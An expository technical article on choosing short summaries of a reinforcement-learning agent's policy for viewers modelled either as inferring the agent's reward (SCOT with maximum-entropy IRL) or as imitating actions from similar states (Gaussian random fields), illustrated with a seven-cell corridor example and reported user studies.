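# Inverse-planning and imitation models of the viewer in agent policy summaries

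## What is an agent summary, and why does choosing one require a model of the viewer?

An agent policy summary is a short selection of an artificial agent's decisions, which a person studies to predict what the agent will do in situations the summary leaves out. The agent might steer a car, recommend drug treatments or play a video game. Its policy, the rule it follows in choosing actions, covers every situation it can meet. There are usually far more of these than anyone could look through, and a summary has room for only a dozen or two. Work on such summaries is part of explainable reinforcement learning, the study of how to make agents trained by reward understandable to people. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed more than 250 works in that field and counted 29 that summarise policies, 13 of them by showing sequences of states and actions.

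Many explanation methods deal with a decision the agent has already made, such as why a car braked, whereas a summary is for use beforehand. In *Agent Strategy Summarization*, Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2018) named three occasions for one: choosing between rival systems, working alongside a system, and deciding how much autonomy to give it. Listing the agent's action in every situation would in principle serve all three, but a real system has far too many situations to list. A self-driving car's situation combines speed, weather, road conditions, distances and readings from several kinds of sensor. Even an experienced driver has never considered many of these combinations, such as a tyre exploding on the car in front.

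So a person or a program has to choose what to show. Whether the choice is good depends on what the viewer will conclude from it. The viewer is the person (or, in some experiments, the simulated person) who sees the summary and predicts the rest of the agent's behavior.

### States, actions, rewards and policies

The usual mathematical description of an agent's world is the Markov decision process. Its *states* are the situations the agent can be in, and its *actions* are the things the agent can do in them. A *transition function* gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action. A *reward function* assigns a number to each state and action, and the agent's task is to collect as much reward as possible over time. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, gives earlier rewards more weight by multiplying a reward that arrives *t* steps from now by $\gamma^t$.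 The *policy* π is the rule that gives the agent's action in every state, and its *value* is the expected total discounted reward from following it.

An agent moves along a corridor of seven cells, numbered 1 to 7 from left to right. Cell 4 is blue and the rest are white. The states are the seven cells, and the actions are left, right and stay. Transitions are certain. Left and right move the agent one cell, except that a step into the wall at either end leaves it where it was. The agent earns 1 for each time step it spends on blue and nothing on white. Its policy is to walk to blue and stay there, which means right in cells 1 to 3, stay in cell 4, and left in cells 5 to 7. With γ at 0.9, an agent that starts on blue earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, for a total of 10. From cell 3, the same rewards start one step later and total 9. From cell 1, they start three steps later and total 7.29.

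States also have *features*, the measured properties from which a program computes rewards or similarities. In the corridor these could be a cell's colour and its number. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) used a simulated car whose features included its closeness to another car, its acceleration and how much it turned. The car's reward was a weighted sum of its features, with each weight setting how much that feature mattered. Changing the penalty on closeness from heavy to light turns a defensive driver into one who cuts in. The corridor agent's reward has a weight of 1 on blueness and 0 on the cell number.

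### Two readings of the same summary

Suppose a viewer sees the corridor agent go right in cell 3 and stay in cell 4. What will the agent do in cell 6?

One viewer, the *reward-inferring viewer*, reasons about the agent's goal. The agent left a white cell for the blue one and then stopped, so its goal is probably to be on blue. The way to blue from cell 6 is left, so the viewer predicts left, even though that action never appears in the summary. Psychologists call this reasoning inverse planning. Its computational model is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers from behaviour a reward that would explain it. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an everyday example in which a robot takes a two-step detour around a patch of mud. An onlooker compares the detour with the direct route the robot could have taken and infers that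 the robot puts a negative reward on mud. The onlooker can then predict what the robot will do in other places by planning with that reward. To reason this way, the viewer must know what each action does and where the blue cell or the mud is.

The *imitating viewer* does not reason about a goal and predicts the action that the agent took in similar states. Its prediction for cell 6 depends on how similarity is defined. If similar means nearby, the closest decision in the summary is the one in cell 4, so the viewer predicts *stay*. If similar means the same colour, cell 6 is white like cell 3, so the viewer predicts *right*. Both predictions are incorrect, and no other definition of similarity would help, because a viewer who only copies can never predict an action that the summary does not contain. Imitation learning (IL) models this viewer computationally by fitting a direct mapping from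 states to actions.

People describe making predictions in both ways. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) asked participants how they had predicted the agents' actions. One participant, who had studied an agent on a grid of coloured tiles, wrote that it "seems to be always working towards a blue square". Another, who had seen an agent's treatments for simulated patients, said they chose "based on the similarity of the blood tests levels".

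### The reconstruction objective

Lage and colleagues turned the choice of a summary into an optimisation problem. Let $D$ be the complete list of the agent's state-action pairs; in the corridor, where each cell has one action, it has seven entries. A summary is a set of *k* of them, $T = \langle\langle s_1, a_1\rangle, \ldots, \langle s_k, a_k\rangle\rangle$, and the best one solves

$$\max_{T \subseteq D}\; \rho\big(\hat{\pi}(T, M),\, \pi^*\big) \quad \text{subject to } |T| = k.$$

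The agent's true policy is $\pi^*$. The model of the viewer, $M$, takes a handful of state-action pairs, $T$, and returns an action for every state. Its output is the reconstructed policy, $\hat{\pi}(T, M)$, which is how a viewer of type $M$ would expect the agent to act after seeing $T$. The function ρ measures how similar the reconstructed policy is to the true one, and the task is to find the *k* state-action pairs that maximize this similarity.

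The agent determines $D$ and $\pi^*$, and the viewer's patience limits *k*, so the designer has to choose $M$ and ρ. $M$ is harder to choose because it is an assumption about how someone else thinks. The $M$ in the formula is the *extraction model*, the assumption used to select the summary. The way the viewer naturally fills in the rest of the policy is the *reconstruction model*. The mathematics doesn't guarantee that the two models agree. They are *matched* if they do and *mismatched* if they don't. A *reward summary* is chosen for a viewer who infers rewards, and an *imitation summary* is chosen for a viewer who imitates.

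For ρ, Lage and colleagues used two measures of reconstruction quality. *Reconstruction accuracy* is the share of states outside the summary for which the viewer predicts the right action. *Value difference* is the gap in earned reward between the agent's policy and the reconstructed one. They reported both because their imitation summaries maximise accuracy directly, while their reward summaries are designed to convey a reward under which the agent's own policy is best, which reduces the value difference only indirectly.

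The measures can disagree, even in the corridor. An imitating viewer who goes by nearness and sees the earlier summary, right in cell 3 and stay in cell 4, predicts the action correctly in cells 1 and 2 and incorrectly in cells 5, 6 and 7, for an accuracy of two in five. An agent that followed these predictions would never reach blue from the right-hand side. Averaged over the seven starting cells, it would earn 4.91, against 8.40 for the real agent, a value difference of 3.48.

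If the same viewer instead sees the agent go right in cell 3 and left in cell 5, accuracy doubles to four in five, because the viewer copies right to cells 1 and 2 and left to cells 6 and 7. The one mistake is in cell 4, which holds all the reward. The viewer has never seen the agent stay, so they have to guess left or right there. The imagined agent therefore steps off blue and back on forever, earning 4.42 on average, and the value difference rises to 3.98. The new summary is much better by accuracy but somewhat worse by value. Given either summary, the reward-inferring viewer would most likely guess that blue gives the reward and get every cell right.

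### Why a model stands in for the person

Machine teaching means choosing examples that will lead a learner to a target the teacher already has. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, illustrate it with a geologist who can tell igneous from sedimentary rock but cannot put that boundary directly into students' minds, and so shows them well-chosen samples. A computer that has an agent's policy is in much the same position with the viewer.

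The right examples depend on how the learner learns. Zhu and colleagues show this with a learner who fits a straight line through the origin and pulls its slope towards zero with a fixed strength, a common safeguard against overreacting to data. The teacher wants the learner to arrive at a slope of 1 and believes the pull has strength 1, so the teacher shows a single point at *x* = 1, *y* = 2, deliberately above the true line. A learner with that pull arrives at exactly 1, but a learner whose pull has strength 2 arrives at two thirds. This teacher could invent a point off the line, but every pair in a summary must be something the agent really does, so a summariser can only choose which pairs to show.

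The program needs $M$ because building a summary by querying a person would be impractical. It would have to show a summary, collect the viewer's predictions, add the pair that corrected them best, and repeat. In slides for a talk on *Toward Robust Summarization of Agent Policies*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues describe this as "Hard to query humans at each step". Their grid experiment used 81 cells and summaries of 24 pairs, and there are more than $10^{20}$ ways to choose 24 cells from 81. Even a greedy search, which adds the most helpful pair at each step, would have to try 1,668 candidate summaries and collect predictions for every remaining cell after each one. Almost every candidate would also need a new person, because earlier viewers would remember the previous summary. Huang and colleagues gave each participant only one set of examples because examples of the same reward function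 interfere with one another. A model can make predictions immediately and be reset for each candidate. The search is still hard with a model, since Zhu and colleagues note that even simple machine-teaching problems are NP-hard, and practical methods tend to use greedy selection.

One can choose a summary without a viewer model by picking the states where the agent's choice matters most. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) scores each state by the gap between the rewards the agent expects after its best and worst actions there. It shows short clips around the highest-scoring states, and a variant also avoids clips that resemble each other. In the corridor, cells 3 and 5 score highest, at 1.71 each, so a two-pair summary would never show the agent staying on blue. Participants used the clips to pick the better of two Pac-Man players. In the first experiment, with 40 people, the method raised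 the odds of a correct choice about 2.4-fold over random clips and twelvefold over clips from the start of play. In a second experiment, the variant did better still on the hardest comparison. The scores come from the agent's own estimates, so they are less trustworthy when the agent is poor. The experiments also did not test whether people could predict an agent's moves, which is what the reconstruction objective is for.

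### From a posed problem to the 2019 question

Amir and colleagues posed strategy summarisation as a research problem in 2018 and divided it into choosing states, representing them in terms a person can follow, and building an interface for exploring them. The longer journal version, *Summarizing agent strategies* (Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne, 2019), distinguishes selecting states by importance and coverage from selecting them by how well a viewer could reconstruct the policy.

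Huang and colleagues had already developed a method of the reconstruction kind in 2017. They assumed that people infer a car's reward weights from its driving, and had a program pick the traffic scenes that would most increase a viewer's belief in the true weights. A car changing into an empty lane reveals little, because cautious and aggressive cars do it the same way. If another vehicle is alongside, the car has to either cut in or drop back, and its choice shows how it trades one goal against another.

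Their own results cast doubt on the assumption. Participants who had seen the car merge in front of another vehicle, but never behind one, did worse on merge-behind tests than participants who had seen neither manoeuvre. They seemed to expect the car always to do what it had done before. Performance was almost uncorrelated with the number of examples (0.03), but correlated strongly (0.83) with a score that rose with examples of the tested manoeuvre and fell when participants had seen only its opposite. Huang and colleagues concluded that reward inference alone does not capture how people extrapolate, and suggested that people may also learn the policy directly. That is plausible, but reward inference could also explain the mistake, since a viewer might decide after one pushy merge that the car was pushy by nature. Huang and colleagues also mentioned richer features, and a two-stage process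 in which people first guess the manoeuvre and then its details.

In 2019 Lage, Lifschitz, Doshi-Velez and Amir examined what happens when a summary is chosen for people who infer a reward, but its viewers do not always do so. Amir and colleagues illustrated the problem with a search-and-rescue robot. An operator watching its summary might try to work out what the robot values, or might simply learn which action goes with which kind of scene, and nobody knew which. Lage and colleagues therefore built an extraction method for viewers who imitate, to compare with the one for viewers who infer a reward. They tested both methods on both kinds of simulated viewer, then showed summaries of each kind to 147 people.

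## How is a summary chosen for a viewer who infers the agent's reward?

A summary for a viewer who infers the agent's reward has to rule out every reward that would lead the viewer to a wrong plan. Lage and colleagues chose the state-action pairs for this summary with SCOT (Set Cover Optimal Teaching), which Brown and Niekum (2019) designed in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to teach a reward to a machine. Lage and colleagues simulated the viewer with maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) developed in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to predict the routes of taxi drivers.

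### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

IRL takes the states, actions and transitions as known, and looks for a reward under which the observed behaviour would be the best available. The methods in this section all assume that this reward is a weighted sum of features, as it was for the simulated car and the corridor agent:

$$R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s) = w_1\phi_1(s) + \dots + w_n\phi_n(s),$$

where $\phi(s)$ lists the features of state *s* and *w* lists their weights. This is less restrictive than it looks, because a feature can itself be any function of the state. The viewer knows the features and has to find the weights.

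Behaviour never fully determines the weights. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterises the set of all rewards that make a given policy optimal, and identifies the size of that set as the key difficulty. The set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, under which all policies are equally good. In the corridor, suppose the two features are whiteness and blueness, each 0 or 1, and the agent's real weights are 0 for white and 1 for blue. An agent with weights of 0 and 50 would behave identically, and so would one with weights of −2 and −1, which receives a penalty in every cell but a smaller one on blue.

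This ambiguity is harmless within the corridor, since all three agents walk to blue and stay there. Abbeel and Ng (2004) relied on the same fact in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm may never recover the expert's reward, but it performs nearly as well as the expert when measured by that reward.

The ambiguity does matter if the world changes. Suppose cell 1 gets a door that ends the episode. The real agent would ignore it. The agent with weights of −2 and −1 would walk out, because its return is −10 if it stays on blue forever and above −6 if it walks from blue to the door. No summary from the original corridor would let a viewer distinguish the two agents. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows more generally that even unlimited feedback in one environment leaves some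 of the reward undetermined. Its extension of SCOT first picks environments that complement one another and then picks examples within them. With the same amount of teaching, this led to better behaviour in new environments than spreading the examples evenly. Lage and colleagues avoided the problem by testing viewers in the same world that the summary came from.

### From a shown action to a constraint on the reward

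To learn about the weights from an action, the viewer has to compare everything that follows from it with everything that would have followed from another action. *Expected feature counts* describe such a future in terms of features:

$$\mu^{(s,a)} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t) \;\Big|\; s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a,\ \text{then } \pi\Big].$$

The feature expectations $\mu^{(s,a)}$ are the expected discounted totals of each feature when the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its policy. Their dot product with the weights, $w \cdot \mu^{(s,a)}$, gives the value of taking that action.

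In cell 1 of the corridor, with a discount factor of 0.9, the agent moves right. It spends the first three time steps on white, for a white count of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, and the rest on blue, for a blue count of 7.29. If it stayed in cell 1 for one step before setting off, the counts would be 3.439 and 6.561. Stepping left into the wall would have the same result. If the agent acts well, moving right must be worth at least as much as waiting:

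$$2.71\,w_{\text{white}} + 7.29\,w_{\text{blue}} \;\ge\; 3.439\,w_{\text{white}} + 6.561\,w_{\text{blue}}.$$

This simplifies to $0.729\,(w_{\text{blue}} - w_{\text{white}}) \ge 0$, so blue is worth at least as much as white.

All the agent's other decisions lead to the same conclusion. Each of the 10 time steps goes to either white or blue, so possible futures differ only in how many steps go to white. The viewer can therefore infer the whole policy from any single pair, provided that they ignore the case where the colours are worth exactly the same and the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another. After seeing only *right in cell 1*, the viewer predicts that the agent stays in cell 4 and goes left in cells 5, 6 and 7.

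In general, seeing the agent take action *a* in state *s* gives one inequality for every alternative action *b*:

$$w \cdot \big(\mu^{(s,a)} - \mu^{(s,b)}\big) \ge 0.$$

With two features, the possible weights form a plane, and the inequality permits only those on one side of a line through the origin. With more features, the line becomes a flat surface, and the weights on the permitted side form a *half-space*. The *behavioural equivalence class* of a summary is the intersection of its half-spaces, which contains all the weights under which every action in the summary is optimal. The behavioural equivalence class of the policy is the intersection of the half-spaces for all states. Each new pair either shrinks the summary's class or leaves it unchanged, and the summary is complete when its class equals the policy's. Any weights in that class, except those on its edges, where actions can tie,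 will lead a planner to the agent's policy or to one that earns just as much.

Some demonstrations shrink the class of possible rewards much more than others. Brown and Niekum show this on a grid of six cells, in two rows of three. The episode ends in the top left cell, the top middle cell is grey, and the others are white. From the top right corner, the agent could reach the end in two moves by crossing the grey cell, but it takes four moves to go around along the bottom row. Two inequalities define the rewards that explain the whole policy. The reward for white is at most zero, since otherwise the agent would put off finishing, and the reward for grey is at most 2.539 times the reward for white. If a step on white has a reward of −1, the longer route becomes worthwhile when a step on grey has a reward of −2.539 or lower.

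A demonstration from the top right corner yields both inequalities, so it is as informative as the complete policy. A demonstration that starts in the bottom row is less informative. From the bottom right cell, for example, the end is three moves away whether or not the agent crosses grey, so avoiding grey shows only that grey is no better than white. The viewer may still believe that the two are equally good, and would then predict that an agent in the top right corner goes straight through grey.

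In *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the robot that detours around mud conveys its reward in the same way. Its penalty is 3 for mud and 1 for each action. The two-action detour shows that the penalty for mud is at least as large as the penalty for two actions. In a second demonstration, the detour would take four actions, so the robot drives through the mud instead, which puts an upper limit on the mud penalty.

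A person may learn less from such a short summary than a viewer who draws these inferences perfectly. When Huang and colleagues chose traffic scenes for a perfect viewer, their program stopped after one scene, because the best way to drive through it was at least slightly different for every set of weights under consideration. A person would have had to notice those slight differences to infer the right weights. Participants did significantly better with scenes chosen for a viewer who cannot tell similar trajectories apart.

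### Choosing the pairs with SCOT

SCOT searches for a small set of *trajectories* (runs of consecutive state-action pairs) that together shrink the class of possible weights as far as the whole policy would. It has five steps.

1. Compute the agent's policy from its reward, and the expected feature counts of every action in every state. The counts for an action equal the features of the current state plus γ times the expected counts from the next state, so a computer can solve for them directly.
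2. In every state, subtract the counts of each alternative action from the counts of the agent's own action. Each difference defines a half-space, and together they define the policy's class.
3. Remove the redundant half-spaces. SCOT scales the differences to the same length and deletes duplicates and zeros. It then takes out each remaining inequality in turn and uses linear programming to check whether any weights that satisfy the others could violate it. If none could, the inequality adds nothing and stays out.
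4. Follow the policy from every possible starting state to get candidate trajectories, and record which of the remaining inequalities each one yields.
5. Pick the trajectory that yields the most inequalities and cross those off. Repeat with what is left until every inequality has been crossed off.

In the corridor, step 2 gives 14 differences, two for each cell. They all point in the same direction, so step 3 keeps only one, and step 5 finishes after picking one trajectory. In the six-cell grid, two inequalities remain, and the trajectory from the top right corner covers both.

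The last step is a *set cover* problem, where the aim is to cover a list of items with as few sets as possible. Brown and Niekum state the greedy method's guarantee as a factor of 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. But that factor applies when the number of trajectories is fixed, in which case the greedy method covers at least 63% as many inequalities as the best choice of the same number. If every inequality must be covered, the greedy method can use more trajectories than necessary, by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of inequalities.

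SCOT's main advantage is speed, because it solves one planning problem and no IRL problems. Brown and Niekum compared it with an earlier algorithm by Cakmak and Lopes, which keeps adding demonstrations to shrink the volume of possible weights, estimating that volume by random sampling. On 20 random 9-by-9 grids with eight features, SCOT took about a second and chose 17 pairs on average, and a learner who saw them went wrong in 0.7% of states. The older algorithm took almost three hours at its most careful setting and stopped at about eight pairs, and the learner went wrong in 19% of states. One reason is that if it shows two equally good actions in the same state, the remaining weights lie on a flat surface, which has no volume, so the algorithm stops as if no uncertainty remained.

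SCOT chooses its own summary length, but Lage and colleagues needed a fixed length to compare summaries chosen for different viewers. They set a budget of *k* pairs and a trajectory length *l*, which allows *k*/*l* trajectories. The grid summary they showed to people had 24 pairs, in six trajectories of four steps. Their version of SCOT stops when the budget runs out, even if it has not covered every inequality. If it covers them all before then, it fills the remaining places with random trajectories.

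Both changes have drawbacks. Lage and colleagues define the similarity measure ρ for this method as infinite if the viewer's reward falls inside the policy's class and zero otherwise, so a summary that stops early may score zero even if it covers nearly every inequality. The random trajectories give a perfect reward-inferring viewer no new information. In a two-pair summary of the corridor, the second pair would be filler, and a designer could replace it with something else, such as a pair that helps a viewer who imitates.

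### The simulated viewer

After seeing a summary, a viewer still has a whole class of possible weights and has to settle on some of them before making predictions. One approach is to look for weights that lead to behaviour with the same feature counts as the demonstrations. If the reward is linear in the features, equal counts mean equal reward. But many mixtures of behaviour can produce the same counts. Ziebart and colleagues resolved this with the principle of maximum entropy: among all the probability distributions over trajectories that match the observed counts, choose the one that is otherwise least committed to any particular trajectory. When transitions are certain, the probability of a trajectory ζ is

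$$P(\zeta \mid w) = \frac{e^{\,w \cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(w)},$$

where $f_\zeta$ is the total of each feature along the trajectory, and $Z(w)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and the probability rises exponentially with the reward.

To find the weights, a program starts with a guess, works out the feature counts that the formula would produce, and changes each weight in proportion to the gap between the observed and expected counts. Suppose the viewer watches the corridor agent for ten time steps from cell 1. Without discounting, the agent spends three steps on white and seven on blue. If both weights start at zero, every sequence of moves is equally likely. Most sequences keep the agent near the left wall, so the average time on blue is only 0.63 steps. Because of the gap of 6.37, the program raises the weight on blue and lowers the weight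 on white. The gap is smaller in the next round, which uses the new weights. It never closes, because an agent starting from cell 1 can spend at most seven of the ten steps on blue, so the program needs a rule for when to stop. Lage and colleagues ran at most 100 rounds, and stopped sooner if the rewards changed by less than 0.00001 between rounds.

The model has predicted people's behavior well. Ziebart and colleagues fitted it to more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. On trips not used for fitting, its predicted routes shared 78.8% of their distance with the actual routes, against 72.4% for a model that always predicts the fastest route. Other IRL models scored between 75.3% and 77.7%. But these results are about how drivers choose their own routes, while a viewer of a summary has to interpret someone else's choices.

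Huang and colleagues modelled a viewer who starts with a range of possible reward weights and updates the probability of each by Bayes' rule after every example. An exact viewer rules out any weights under which the car's trajectory is not the best one. Huang and colleagues also tried five approximate viewers, who keep weights, or only lower their probability, when the trajectory is close to the best. Closeness could mean similar reward, similar position on the road or the same general manoeuvre. If it means similar reward, and weights become exponentially less likely as the shortfall in reward grows, the calculation is the same as in maximum-entropy IRL, although Ziebart and colleagues assume that the demonstrator makes mistakes and Huang and colleagues assume that the viewer does. Similar reward, the definition that fits the viewer Lage and colleagues simulated, was the least successful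 of the three with real participants. Similar position was the most successful, though the differences were only marginally significant (p = 0.07).

The maximum-entropy viewer also differs slightly from the viewer that SCOT assumes. Brown and Niekum prove their guarantee for three other kinds of IRL, all of which treat an error-free demonstration as a set of strict inequalities. A maximum-entropy viewer who matches feature counts along a trajectory may need to see more. In the corridor, SCOT treats one move right from cell 1 as a sufficient demonstration, because it counts the blue that the agent will reach later. But that step passes only white cells, as any other step from cell 1 would, so a viewer who matches counts over that step alone learns nothing from it. Longer trajectories narrow the difference. When Lage and colleagues gave the maximum-entropy viewer the grid summary with four-step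 trajectories, the viewer predicted 91% of the remaining actions correctly.

Later models of the viewer keep the half-spaces but make them less strict. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) represents a person's beliefs as a cloud of possible weights, and updates it as the person watches demonstrations and takes tests. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) uses the same kind of cloud and describes the update. Weights that satisfy a new inequality all gain probability equally, while weights that violate it become exponentially less likely the further they are from the boundary. A person can therefore misread one demonstration and still recover the right weights later. Narayan kept the assumption that people learn by IRL, and found that participants who reasoned in something like that way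 predicted the robots best, though others reasoned differently.

### What the viewer has to know and believe

Psychologists have evidence that people infer goals from actions. For a reward summary to work, the viewer must also consider the right features, know how actions change the world, be able to plan, and believe that the agent acts well.

The features determine which explanations the viewer considers. In the corridor, one pair is enough if colour is the only candidate. But if the viewer thinks the agent might also care about the cell number, *right in cell 1* is just as consistent with an agent heading for the right-hand end, and a viewer who believes this will predict *right* almost everywhere. Adding *left in cell 7* rules out that explanation. Together the two pairs show that being on blue is worth at least 3.35 times as much as being one cell further along in either direction, which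 is enough to determine the whole policy. The extra feature therefore doubles the length of the shortest complete summary, and SCOT will not include the second pair unless the designer has thought of that feature.

Huang and colleagues assumed that viewers know the relevant features, and *Reasoning about Counterfactuals* tried to ensure this by telling participants what the features were. But telling people doesn't always work. Lage and colleagues told their participants that the grid agent based its decisions only on colour, and one still thought it was trying to reach the centre of the screen.

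It is easy to assume that a viewer knows the transitions on a grid, where an arrow pointing left means a move to the left. This is much harder to assume in the HIV treatment simulator that Lage and colleagues also used, where each state consists of six blood measurements and each action is a combination of two drugs. A reward-inferring viewer has to know how every combination changes the measurements. To give their simulated viewer this knowledge, Lage and colleagues sorted the continuous states into 100 clusters and built a table of transitions between them, which a person looking at a page of bar charts does not have.

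The viewer needs planning both to turn the inferred reward into predictions and to interpret the summary, because each inequality compares what the agent did with what it could have done. In each of SCOT's alternatives, the agent takes one different action and then returns to its usual policy. These alternatives are efficient to compute, but *Reasoning about Counterfactuals* argues that people do not think of them. In the mud example, one alternative has the robot swerve around the first patch and then drive through mud later, which makes no sense under any reward. A person would more naturally compare the robot's route with one that avoids the mud completely.

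The study therefore sampled rewards that a person might have in mind, worked out the best route under each, and chose demonstrations that differed from those routes. It tested this method against the standard alternatives with 216 people. Success on difficult predictions rose from 37% to 44%, but success on easy ones fell from 90% to 83%, and the overall difference was not significant. The standard alternatives may not resemble anything a viewer has in mind, but replacing them with more natural ones did not produce a better summary on average.

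Finally, the viewer must believe that the agent is good at getting what it wants. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that every IRL method needs a model of how behaviour relates to reward, and that this relationship is very complex in humans. An artificial agent may come closer to the ideal, and SCOT's guarantee requires demonstrations without errors. But people often study a summary to find out where an agent goes wrong. Suppose a fault makes the corridor agent go left in cell 2, so that from cell 1 it steps right, steps back, and never reaches blue. A viewer who sees *left in cell 2* and *right in cell 3*, and treats both as strict evidence, must conclude that white is at least as good as blue and that blue is at least as good as white. This is only possible if the agent doesn't care where it is. A more forgiving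 viewer could dismiss the wrong turn as noise, but would then expect the agent to get from cell 1 to blue without trouble. Neither viewer would predict the fault, because no reward based on colour explains it. An imitating viewer would expect to see the fault again in similar states, because imitation doesn't require an explanation.

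## How is a summary chosen for a viewer who copies actions from similar states?

A summary for a viewer who imitates must include an example of the right action close to every state where the viewer may have to predict one. The reasons behind the action do not matter, so this viewer does not need to know the transitions, plan, or assume that the agent is competent. But the designer has to decide what makes two states similar. In *Toward Robust Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) wrote that to their knowledge nobody had studied how to extract summaries for such a viewer. They took the simulated viewer and the selection method from machine learning. In their main study, Lage and colleagues also pointed to exemplar theory in psychology, which holds that people classify new things by their similarity to remembered ones.

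### How actions spread from state to state

The simulated viewer is a *Gaussian random field*. Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty (2003), in *Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions*, developed it to classify large collections of items, such as scanned digits and newsgroup posts, when only a few have labels. In a policy summary, the items are states and the labels are actions. The viewer is given the actions for the *k* states in the summary and predicts the actions for all the others.

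The method treats every state as a node in a graph and links states to one another. Each link has a weight $w_{ij}$, which is large if states *i* and *j* are similar. Consider one action first, say *right*. Every state gets a number $f(i)$. It is 1 if the summary shows the agent going right there, 0 if the summary shows another action, and something in between if the state is unseen. The numbers for the unseen states are the ones that minimise the energy

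$$E(f) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,\big(f(i) - f(j)\big)^2,$$

which is high when similar states have different numbers. The "Gaussian" in the name comes from giving each possible set of numbers a probability proportional to $e^{-\beta E(f)}$. Lage and colleagues set β to 1, but any positive value would give the same predictions, because β changes how quickly the probability falls off and not where it peaks.

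At the minimum, the number for each unseen state is the weighted average of its neighbours' numbers:

$$f(j) = \frac{\sum_i w_{ij} f(i)}{\sum_i w_{ij}}.$$

Functions with this property are called *harmonic*. Since every unseen state has one such equation, a computer can solve them all together. Let *W* be the table of weights, *D* a diagonal matrix with each state's total weight, and $L = D - W$. If *T* stands for the states in the summary and *U* for the unseen ones, the solution is

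$$f_U = -L_{UU}^{-1}\, L_{UT}\, f_T.$$

Suppose each cell in the corridor is linked only to its neighbours, with weight 1. The summary shows *right* in cell 1 and *stay* in cell 4. For the action *right*, cell 1 gets 1 and cell 4 gets 0. Cell 2 must be the average of cells 1 and 3, and cell 3 the average of cells 2 and 4, so they get 2/3 and 1/3. On a chain like this, the numbers always change linearly between two labelled cells and stay constant beyond the last one, so cells 5, 6 and 7 all get 0.

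Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty also interpret $f(j)$ as the probability that a random walker starting at unseen state $j$ ends at a state labelled with the action in question. The walker moves along links at random, favouring heavy ones, and stops at the first labelled state it reaches. From cell 2, the walker has a two in three chance of reaching cell 1 before cell 4.

Lage and colleagues used *one-versus-rest* classification to handle several actions. The program repeats the calculation for each action, labelling a summary state 1 if the agent takes that action there and 0 otherwise. This gives an unseen state one score per action, and the scores add up to 1. Lage and colleagues describe a cut-off of 0.5 for turning scores into predictions. With two actions, one will pass the cut-off unless they tie, but with three, the scores could be 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and none would pass. The corridor examples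 below therefore use the action with the highest score, which gives the same prediction as the cut-off whenever an action passes 0.5.

### Choosing the pairs

The selection rule comes from *active learning*, in which an algorithm selects which items to have labelled. An ordinary active learning algorithm doesn't have an item's label before selecting it, so it estimates how many errors would remain after each possible label and averages these estimates, weighted by the estimated probability of each label. A program that summarises a policy already has the labels, which are the agent's actions in every state, so it can count the remaining errors directly.

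The program starts with an empty summary. It tries adding each available pair in turn, recomputes the viewer's predictions, and counts how many unseen states the viewer would get wrong. It keeps the pair that leaves the fewest errors, and repeats this until the summary has *k* pairs. In symbols, each step adds the pair for the state

$$s^{*} = \arg\min_{s \in U}\; \Big|\big\{\, x \in U \setminus \{s\} \,:\, \hat{\pi}^{+}(x) \neq \pi^{*}(x) \,\big\}\Big|,$$

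where $\hat{\pi}^{+}$ is the viewer's reconstruction with the candidate pair included, and the vertical bars give the number of states in the set. Lage and colleagues printed the rule in a different notation, with an equals sign where this formula has ≠. Read literally, it counts correct predictions and picks the pair that leaves the fewest of them. This is almost certainly a misprint. Their text describes the rule as minimising the 0/1 loss, which is the number of errors, and a program that maximised errors would hardly have produced the HIV summary from which their imitating viewer predicted 89% of unseen states correctly.

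The closed formula makes it practical to recompute the predictions this often. The matrix $L_{UU}$ is the same for every action, and adding a pair to the summary only deletes one row and one column from it, so the program can update the old solution instead of starting again.

The corridor shows how much the choice of pairs matters. The table gives the viewer's predictions from three summaries of three pairs each. Each summary's pairs are in bold, and errors are marked ✗.

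| Cells in the summary | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Unseen cells correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 7 | **right** | right | stay ✗ | **stay** | stay ✗ | left | **left** | 2 of 4 |
| 1, 2, 7 | **right** | **right** | right | right ✗ | left | left | **left** | 3 of 4 |
| 3, 4, 5 | right | right | **right** | **stay** | **left** | left | left | 4 of 4 |

The first summary is evenly spaced and includes all three actions, but it leads the viewer to imagine an agent that stops one cell short of blue. Cell 3 is one step from *stay* and two steps from *right*, so *stay* outweighs *right* there by 2/3 to 1/3, and the same happens in cell 5. Averaged over the seven starting cells, the imagined agent would earn 1.43, against 8.40 for the real agent.

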